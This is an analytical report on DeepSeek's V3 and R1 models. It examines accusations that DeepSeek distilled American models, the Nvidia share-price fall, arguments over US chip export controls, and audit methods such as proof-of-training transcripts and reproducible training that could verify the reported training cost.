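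A replication by Tsinghua University and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, came closer. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning and reached 50% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model, using twice as many steps. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B one week after o1 appeared, which left almost no time for o1's answers to enter its pre-training text.

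When the team tried to reproduce the result with a plain version of DeepSeek's published algorithm, it reached only 30%, and it had to make several changes before it surpassed DeepSeek. Critics could argue from this gap that DeepSeek had left something out, but the team closed it by changing the training method, so the missing part did not have to be copied reasoning.

Experiments with Qwen models face a more awkward objection. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random scores, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its result on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with about 29 points when they used correct scores. Llama and the open model OLMo generally did not benefit from random scores. Much of Qwen's improvement therefore seems to come from abilities the base model already had, which reinforcement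 learning only makes it use more often.

DeepSeek similarly explained R1 by writing that V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematical and programming text, including reasoning, and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. ChatGPT may have written some of that text. The replications therefore show that deliberate copying of o1 isn't needed to explain R1, but they can't rule out that OpenAI's outputs contributed to it.

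Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, came to much the same view. He told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out that R1 was trained on examples from OpenAI's models, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

### The American agencies' advisory

The most direct official accusation came on 8 September 2026, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of systematically extracting abilities from American models. They said DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 and had used the results to train R1 and V3.

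In the advisory, the agencies also call the $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". They did not dispute the GPU hours, and DeepSeek's table does leave out all data costs.

The agencies then listed 12 American models and wrote that DeepSeek had distilled data from them for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of these models did not exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

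| American models on the list | When they came out | Available before the original V3 and R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Not exact product names; GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025 | Mini possibly, Nano probably not |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | No |
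| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At least eight of the 12 models came out too late to have contributed to the original V3 or R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even came out after the period the agencies gave. The agencies most likely meant later versions as well, since DeepSeek kept releasing updated models under the V3 and R1 names during 2025. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek published in December 2024.

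GPT-4 and GPT-4o remain possible sources for the original models, and the agencies' starting date of late 2024 fits what Microsoft reportedly saw that autumn. However, the advisory's section on DeepSeek gives no number of requests and no date for any particular model. The skills it lists include legal work, creative writing and answering questions, but not competition mathematics, for which R1 became known.

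The agencies may have strong classified evidence, because intelligence services can obtain records that companies cannot and often withhold details to protect their sources. So outsiders can reasonably give the advisory some weight, but they can't check it, and the mismatched dates are a reason for caution about its claims on the first V3 and R1.

Later official statements add less evidence than one would expect from their number. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their review drew on the September advisory, so the two documents are not fully independent.

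In written testimony to the House in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve R1. The revised R1 paper discusses distillation at length, but mainly the use of R1 to train smaller models. It acknowledges only that the web text used for training contained some OpenAI outputs.

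### China's defence and Reuters' documents

Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. US Commerce Department officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official cited in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied American accusations earlier in the year, saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

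Reuters' own evidence came from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Some of it is public research that names the American models used. In November 2024, a month before V3's release, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and having GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

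The Shanghai project shows that Chinese researchers could use o1's answers for training before DeepSeek released V3, even though OpenAI hid the full reasoning. This makes the accusation against DeepSeek more plausible, but the project involved a different team and a different model.

The US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views concern the whole Chinese industry up to 2026, so neither shows how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's progress in 2024.

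White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April 2026 that abilities gained this way may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could slow a company that needs new answers for each new model, but it would not affect V3 or R1, since anyone who has downloaded their weights can keep using them.

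## What did investors and governments conclude, and did the evidence support them?

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% lower. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10% and the Nasdaq index by 3.1%.

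Many investors took DeepSeek's low reported training cost of $5.576 million as a sign that the world would need fewer chips. People in Washington argued over whether it showed that American export controls had failed. Either conclusion depended on quantities that the figure does not measure.

### Why the market fell a month late

DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in late December, and no comparable fall followed. Dario Amodei wrote in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice in December. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.

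R1 changed how people interpreted the earlier cost figure. V3 had come close to ordinary chatbots such as GPT-4o, but R1 matched o1, the kind of model that American companies were presenting as their next advance. DeepSeek also charged far less for R1 than OpenAI did for o1, and it launched a free public assistant. A Reuters story carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, linked the fall in share prices to the assistant. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, which they couldn't with o1.

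Investors had no new evidence about training compute when share prices fell. R1 had come out on 20 January, a US public holiday, so they had already had four trading days to react to it. They were probably responding to the attention R1 was getting and to V3's cost, which many people had by then attributed to R1.

### From a cheap training run to fewer chips

The investors' reasoning seems to have had four steps:

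1. DeepSeek trained a model close to the best American ones for about $6 million.
2. Other companies can use the same methods.
3. They will therefore buy fewer chips than they had planned.
4. Nvidia will earn less than its share price assumed.

The first step is roughly right for the final training run alone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports, however, that Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research. The second step is also reasonable, since DeepSeek had published its methods.

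The third step follows only if companies want a roughly fixed amount of AI and will stop buying chips once they have it. Final runs are also a small part of companies' chip use. Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to run finished models for customers. (Lennart Heim studies computing power and AI policy at RAND, an American research organisation.) Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 10% to 23% of the compute that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used for research. These ranges imply that final runs take about 2% to 9% of all AI computing, so demand for chips would hardly fall even if final runs needed none.

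Investors had reason to worry about more than the cost of the final training run. V3's design also made the model cheaper to serve to customers, and serving uses most of the computing.

Investors also didn't have to be sure that demand would fall. If they saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half as much as they had thought, its price should have dropped by a sixth, or about 17%. The fall, which Amodei called "baffling", is easier to understand as a response to uncertainty than as a firm prediction.

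### Could cheaper AI increase the demand for chips?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many more uses for cheaper power. Many commentators applied the same argument to AI after Nvidia's share price fell.

Whether it holds depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the price of AI falls in line with the chip time it needs, then:

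new chip demand / old chip demand = (new chip time per task / old chip time per task)^(1 − elasticity)

Suppose each task needs a tenth of the chip time it did before. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use AI about 3 times as much, and chip demand falls by two thirds. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use it about 32 times as much, and chip demand roughly triples. With an elasticity of 1, chip demand doesn't change.

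Nobody had a reliable estimate of this elasticity for AI in January 2025. The Jevons argument was therefore a good reason to doubt the investors' conclusion, but it didn't prove that demand would rise. Even if demand rises in the long run, orders can fall for a year or two before new uses appear, and some of the new orders may go to Nvidia's competitors.

Amodei applied a stronger version of the argument to training. He wrote that developers put any savings into training better models, and end up spending more, because a more capable model is worth so much. Heim and Huang distinguished an "access effect", in which smaller companies can afford an ability that was once expensive, from a "performance effect", in which companies with large clusters use the same methods to go further. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work as an example of "Test Time Scaling", in which a model does better by using more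 computing to answer each question. Nvidia had a financial interest in this view, since such models need more chips for every answer.

Later spending went against investors' fears. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, among the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, each raised their capital spending in 2025 and planned to raise it again in 2026. DeepSeek's monthly spending on infrastructure was reportedly nearly 16 times as high in the first seven months of 2026 as in 2025.

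Cheap training did not stop total demand for chips from growing, but it is much harder to say whether it caused any of the growth. The American companies might have spent as much if DeepSeek had never published a cost, because they had been increasing their spending before R1 and were also competing to serve reasoning models, which generate far more text per answer.

### Was V3's cost a surprise?

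Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the best American models by about a factor of two in training compute. Together, these estimates implied that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as American models developed a year earlier.

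For comparison, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. The table shows results for different rates of decline, using $30 million for that cost and his factor of two throughout.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Basis | Expected cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | Better algorithms only, from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team | $8.9 million |
| 2.8-fold | Better algorithms only, halving the compute needed every eight months | $5.3 million |
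| 4-fold | Amodei's guess for 2025 | $3.8 million |

The eight-month figure comes from RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, who also wrote that hardware performance for the same cost doubles every two years. Multiplying the two rates gives a 4.0-fold gain a year, the same as Amodei's guess. But if Anthropic trained Sonnet on chips of the H100's generation, V3 gained little from better hardware, and the 2.8-fold rate, which predicts almost exactly what DeepSeek reported, is the fairer comparison.

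The table uses a one-year gap between the models, but Amodei described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. At his fourfold rate, the shorter gap gives an expected cost of $4.7 million to $6.7 million, a range that again includes DeepSeek's figure.

V3's cost was therefore probably near the trend. This is uncertain because "a few $10M's" could mean $20 million or $50 million, and both that figure and the factor of two come from a competitor. Amodei took DeepSeek's $6 million figure at face value but noted that outsiders could not verify the number of tokens. He considered it new that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected cost reduction.

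If V3 was on trend, investors could have used earlier models to work out most of what its cost implied about future demand. The claim that export controls had forced an exceptional breakthrough would also be weaker.

### Did the export controls fail?

People on each side cited DeepSeek's success, but their arguments relied on different quantities.

| Position | Quantity it depends on | What outsiders knew |
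|---|---|---|
| Scarcity made DeepSeek efficient, so the controls backfired | Final-run compute and total fleet | DeepSeek's compute figure was plausible but unverified, and the fleet was an estimate |
| DeepSeek bought its chips before the controls worked | Chip type and date of purchase | In 2026 the weights narrowed the type to the H800, H100 SXM or H200, but DeepSeek has not published purchase records |
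| DeepSeek evaded the controls | Chip type and how DeepSeek obtained the chips | Officials and unnamed sources made accusations, but nobody published proof for V3 |
| A shortage of chips still limits Chinese developers | Total fleet | DeepSeek's founder described a shortage, but nobody outside had counted the chips |
| Chinese progress depends on American models | Distillation | DeepSeek probably collected American outputs, but nobody measured their effect on V3 |

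Two days after the market fall, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls had backfired. It said that engineers with unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers could not simply buy more and so looked for methods that their American competitors had neglected. If China later learns to make leading chips itself, it will have both the chips and the methods. Brookings added that a black market in chips and remote access to computers in other countries already weakened the controls.

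Carter Price and Brien Alkire, also of RAND, gave this account some support. They thought the chip limits had pushed Chinese companies to optimise, according to a RAND newsletter. V3's software also fits this account, because DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links that Nvidia had introduced to comply with the rules.

Brookings made its conclusion conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, which was sensible in January 2025. The argument also depends on DeepSeek having been short of chips, which accurate GPU hours for one run can't establish. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips would suggest that the company had no severe shortage. Brookings discloses unrestricted donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. It says that donations don't influence its authors' findings, but cloud companies have a commercial interest in looser rules.

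Lin and Heim argued persuasively that if scarce computing power led to better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. They and Huang suggested that DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from plentiful computing in earlier years, because researchers find efficient methods by trying many that fail. DeepSeek had access to 10,000 A100s before the export controls began. To show that the controls had helped China overall, critics of the controls would have to compare what DeepSeek achieved with what it would have achieved with more chips, which nobody can observe.

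#### Chips from before the controls

Most defenders of the controls argued that V3 came too early to test them. Heim and Huang said the real restrictions began in October 2023, when the government banned the H800. A data centre built before then could keep working for years, so the effect would appear only when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their clusters. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* made the same point, but it stated as fact that DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before the ban, which is likely but undocumented.

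Lin and Heim added that a faster ban would have left DeepSeek with H20s, whose peak speed is 6.7 times lower than the H800's. At V3's utilisation, pre-training on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. The actual slowdown would probably have been smaller, because V3's chips spent much of their time waiting for data, and slower chips wait less. If H20s had run at 40% of their peak, the same work would have taken about five months, or 54 days on about 6,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to several times that many H20s.

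An earlier ban would therefore have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, as Lin and Heim claimed, but would not necessarily have prevented its training. Outsiders can estimate the delay only from the reported GPU hours, if those are true.

Heim had no chips or models to sell, which makes him more independent than most people in the debate. But he specialises in computing power as a tool for governing AI, so he had a professional stake in whether that tool works.

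#### Amodei's case for the controls

Amodei defended the controls differently. He argued that they were not the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency, because its reported 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, were within a factor of two or three of what American companies had. He said the controls were designed to prevent China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful AI to need in 2026 or 2027, not to stop a company from getting tens of thousands. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but would find it hard to hide $10 billion.

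This is the strongest version of the case for controls because V3, a single run on 2,048 chips, can't refute it, though V3 can't confirm it either. Amodei went further and argued that DeepSeek's reported mix of H100s, H800s and H20s showed the controls "actually working", since otherwise the company would have had only H100s. That argument relies on an estimate that he acknowledged might be wrong.

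Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, a claim he later corrected. Heim and Huang's article described a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. Counting Amodei's correction, supporters of the export controls had given three accounts of DeepSeek's chips, with different implications for whether the company had broken the rules.

Amodei had argued for stricter export controls before R1 came out, but his company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. He acknowledged this indirectly by writing that the controls were not a way to avoid competition.

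#### What DeepSeek's founder said about chips

The best-known evidence of a chip shortage at DeepSeek came from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, six months before R1. He told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Liang spoke before V3 existed, so he could not have been trying to influence the dispute over its cost, but he did have an interest in seeing the export controls lifted.

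Heim and Huang also cited Liang as acknowledging a fourfold compute disadvantage. In the interview, he estimated that weaker model designs and training doubled the computing Chinese developers needed, and that learning less from their data doubled it again. This gap in methods isn't evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had. The estimate also predates V3, whose reported efficiency suggests that the company had closed much of the gap by December.

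Two years later, minutes from a meeting between Liang and investors leaked. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told them that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. He added that larger Chinese companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording, he also said that American companies had not learned to control costs as well because they didn't have to.

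If the minutes are genuine, they support parts of every position. In them, Liang linked efficiency to necessity and suggested that DeepSeek could get round the controls, but he also described a company limited by its hardware. He was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to reassure investors about the supply of chips.

### Which evidence did officials use?

American officials rarely based their decisions on whether $5.576 million was true.

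| Date | Action | Main evidence | Use of V3's reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | House committee report on DeepSeek | Fleet estimate, distillation, censorship and data security | None in the announcement |
| January 2026 | Letter from the committee's chairman | Nvidia's records of technical help | Quoted the GPU hours as an achievement |
| September 2026 | Advisory from three security agencies | Distillation | Called the dollar figure misleading |
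| November 2026 | Commerce Department rule on remote access | Use of American chips through other countries | None in the stated reason |

#### The 2025 report and the rules that followed

An April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of spying, copying American models and possibly evading export controls. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee's leaders from both parties said DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". Claims Journal (2025) reported that the number came from SemiAnalysis, and it matches SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 Hoppers plus the 10,000 older A100s.

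The wording treats all the chips DeepSeek could use as if it had used them all for its models. It also makes the legal problem look larger than SemiAnalysis's estimate implies. Only about 10,000 of the chips in that estimate were H100s, and the other five sixths were types that Nvidia could once legally sell to China. DeepSeek might have bought some of those after they were banned, but the estimate doesn't show that it did.

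The Commerce Department imposed new restrictions on AI chips at about the same time, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). They affected the H20, which Amodei had wanted banned and which Lin and Heim had called a gap in the rules. Lin and Heim were concerned that the H20, though slow at training, is good at running finished models, and reasoning models need much more computing power for that. Their concern had little to do with V3's final training run.

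The US government relaxed some of its chip export controls, letting Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in the summer of 2025 and later allowing conditional sales of the faster H200. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wanted the Commerce Department to enforce the H200 rule strictly in January 2026, with certification that the chips would not serve military purposes, even if this stopped H200 exports to China altogether.

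Moolenaar's letter is the clearest case of an official using V3's compute figure. He compared V3's GPU hours with the larger amounts that American developers typically use (Reuters, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, 2026). He treated the low figure as evidence of how much Nvidia had helped, although his committee had stressed nine months earlier how many chips DeepSeek had. Politicians could evidently argue for tighter controls whether DeepSeek seemed to have used many chips or few.

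In a later report, the House Select Committee on China acknowledged that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had prioritised efficient models. It argued for restrictions on the grounds that China depends on foreign supplies, including chipmaking equipment, memory, rented American chips and the outputs of American models. That argument doesn't require V3's reported cost to be false.

#### The November 2026 rule

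On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing abroad. The department said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US officials suspected one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Brookings had identified remote access as a weakness almost two years earlier.

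Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre that serves companies based in China and provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

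Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H800 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Renting a cluster like the one DeepSeek reported for V3, with a total TPP of about 32 million, would require a licence, but renting the 512 chips it reported for R1, with a total of about 8 million, would not. The rule would not have stopped V3, though, because DeepSeek reported using its own cluster.

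#### Delays at Chinese developers

Ten days later, Reuters reported signs that American restrictions were slowing Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Z.ai who said it had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and thought the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut off Moonshot's access, and that it had begun distilling Google and Meta models instead.

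This is better evidence that scarcity matters than anything available in January 2025, because it concerns specific models and dates. But it comes from unnamed people, and companies may prefer to blame a late product on foreign restrictions. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so claims about its effects were forecasts. The delay that had already happened was linked to distillation, so it is weak evidence that chip controls in particular had an effect.

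Z.ai also released a smaller model that week, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, critics of the controls can cite it as another case of scarcity leading to efficiency. Supporters of the controls can still point out that the larger model is late.

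## What records would have let outsiders check the claim?

DeepSeek released no records of V3's training, such as the training text, saved intermediate versions of the model or the cluster's logs, so investors and officials had to argue about the model's cost from the company's own table. An auditor with those records could have checked the reported number of training tokens for a few per cent of the run's cost.

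### Proof of training data

A year before DeepSeek released V3, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) described how such an audit could work. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the text in order, the code and settings, the random seed, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). The auditor must keep all of this confidential.

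The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the text. A forger who could choose it freely could pick starting weights close to the finished model and invent a short run between the two. To prevent this, the developer has to calculate the seed from the text:

seed = hash(hash of text 1, hash of text 2, …, a number the developer picks)

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated code, so any change to the declared text would also change the starting weights and the order of the text.

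The auditor then picks some of the segments between checkpoints, repeats the training for each one, and measures how far the result is from the checkpoint the developer reported:

reproduction error = distance between the two results / average distance the two runs moved

An error near zero means that the declared text and settings really do lead from one checkpoint to the next.

Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original run, so a cheaper test covers the rest. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor can measure it for any declared passage:

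memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

On average, a model's memorisation of a passage should be highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that passage. In experiments with a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, this test could detect when as little as 5% of a segment's declared text was missing from training. Choi and colleagues estimated that testing 1% of the text would take about 1.3% of the original run's compute.

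### An audit of V3

Repeating 1% of V3's pre-training would take about 27,000 GPU hours, or $53,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. A cluster like DeepSeek's could finish it in 13 hours. The memorisation tests would take about 35,000 GPU hours, or $69,000.

The main suspicion about V3 was that DeepSeek had trained it on more text than it reported. The memorisation test is no help with this, because the auditor can test only the passages that DeepSeek declares. Repeating segments does help. If a segment contained undeclared text, training on the declared text alone would end somewhere else. The chance of missing the deception depends on how many segments the auditor repeats:

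chance of missing it = (share of honest segments)^(number of segments repeated)

If DeepSeek had saved V3 every 100 steps, its roughly 240,000 steps would make 2,400 segments, and a random 1% sample would contain 24. If half of the segments included undeclared text, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is about one in 17 million. If a tenth did, the chance is 8%. But to double the total amount of text, each segment in that tenth would need 11 times its declared text, and the weights would probably move suspiciously far between checkpoints. An understatement of a few per cent could easily go undetected, though it would hardly have mattered to the dispute.

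Frequent checkpoints take a lot of storage. Eight bytes per weight is enough to store the weight and the running averages that training software keeps for it. At that size, one copy of V3 takes 5.4 terabytes, and 2,400 copies, one every 100 steps, take 13 petabytes. Saving every 1,000 steps would need a tenth of that, but 1% of the run would then contain only two or three segments between checkpoints.

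If the auditor used H800s and DeepSeek's own code, the same work would also test the reported training speed. The auditor could then check both the number of tokens and the GPU time per token, which together determine the GPU hours.

DeepSeek could also have allowed a weaker check, using only the released weights, by disclosing a random sample of training passages with their positions in the run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed that finished models of 1 to 12 billion parameters still predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. They tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from open ones, and in all but six, the match with the original training order would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. A match for DeepSeek's sample would support the declared order, but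 it would not show whether the run also included undeclared text in between.

Auditors could still repeat segments of the training run today if DeepSeek has kept its checkpoints and training text. They would lack the protection the seed can provide unless DeepSeek happened to derive the seed from that text before training began.

### Why two chips give different results

Even an honestly reported training segment doesn't repeat exactly on another type of chip. Computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among their cores, and different chips split them differently. The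 tiny differences grow over thousands of training steps.

An auditor whose chips differ from the developer's therefore has to accept a small reproduction error, and researchers have shown that forgers can exploit this tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for the tolerance in small models. Their method calculates with extra digits and then rounds them off, which erases most differences. Values near a rounding boundary can still differ. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

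With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights. The records took up about 18 megabytes per training step for a GPT-2 model, or 35 kilobytes per token. Even at that rate, records for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take up some 520 petabytes, 40 times as much as the checkpoints.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) instead forced every chip to add numbers in the same order. They trained a model of 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published all the training text, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit, so a large group of volunteers could check the whole run between them.

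This is the largest complete run that outsiders can fully audit, but it used only about a thousandth of V3's training compute. It also took about five times as long as ordinary training. With the same slowdown, V3's pre-training would have cost $27 million at $2 an hour, much more than the disputed figure. Volunteers could not check V3 at home, because its weights alone take about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit form.

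Two other projects in 2026 reduced the extra time. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) used a program on the developer's machines that recorded a fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeated a random 1% of updates during training. The program caught added text that the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues misses. At its highest measured overhead, 19%, it would have added about $1 million to the cost of V3's pre-training. But the method relies on the developer being unable to tamper with a program running on its own computers.

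*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a sum doesn't depend on the order of addition if no step needs rounding. Their software checks whether this holds for each result and recalculates the exceptions exactly. It produced identical weights on AMD and Nvidia chips over 200 training steps. However, it works for a 4-bit number format, and DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8 bits.

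| Test | Largest model trained | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | 20% to 40% longer |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | About 5 times as long |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% longer |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 14 billion (8 billion for the test on two makes of chip) | 12% to 61% longer with larger batches |

V3 has 671 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a test of these methods near that size. Mathematical proofs that training ran correctly would let outsiders check it without repeating any of it, but they are much further from practical use. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of a 10-million-parameter model, and *OVIG* (2026) still describes such proofs as computationally demanding and hard to use for large models.

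### Checking R1

Choi and colleagues excluded reinforcement learning from their method. The developer has to calculate the seed from the training text before training begins, but R1-Zero generated its own training text during training.

Part of the method would still work. If DeepSeek had saved R1-Zero's answers and scores, an auditor could have repeated some of the updates. The auditor could also have regenerated a sample of the answers to check that the model had written them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that this can give identical text on Nvidia hardware if the developer records the chip type, the exact weights and how it divided the model among chips. The software must also avoid certain operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

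### What a valid transcript would leave open

A valid training transcript for V3 would show that the declared training data and code can produce the released weights, and how much computation this took. DeepSeek could also have done training that the transcript doesn't cover, such as experiments or an abandoned full-size attempt.

Checking the transcript would not rule out distillation either. The auditor could search the text for answers that looked like ChatGPT's, but a transcript doesn't record who wrote each passage. To establish authorship, DeepSeek would need to show where it got its data, and the auditor would have to compare that account with the request logs of companies such as OpenAI.

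*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes looking for hidden runs by having each chip occasionally save a signed snapshot of its memory. Every snapshot would have to match some declared transcript. AI chips don't ordinarily do this yet, so outsiders would have needed more conventional records for V3.

| Record | What it could establish | How it could mislead |
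|---|---|---|
| Cluster logs | When each job ran and on how many chips, including failed runs and experiments | The developer can edit its own logs or leave out a second cluster |
| Power readings | How long a data centre was busy | Other work uses power too |
| Purchase and rental contracts | The number and type of chips, and when the developer got them | An affiliate or middleman may have signed them, and they don't show how anyone used the chips |
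| Company accounts | Total spending on computing and staff | Costs shared between models are hard to divide, and an affiliate may have paid some of them |

Cluster logs would be the most useful of these. They would give the GPU hours directly, including time lost to faults, which DeepSeek's total seems to leave out. They would also cover the experiments that the cost table excludes. DeepSeek could have sent a hash of each day's logs to an outside party so that later edits would be detectable. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar system that signs a run's start and end times, chip type, data versions and log hashes and ties them to the released model file. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement could still have been false when it was signed.

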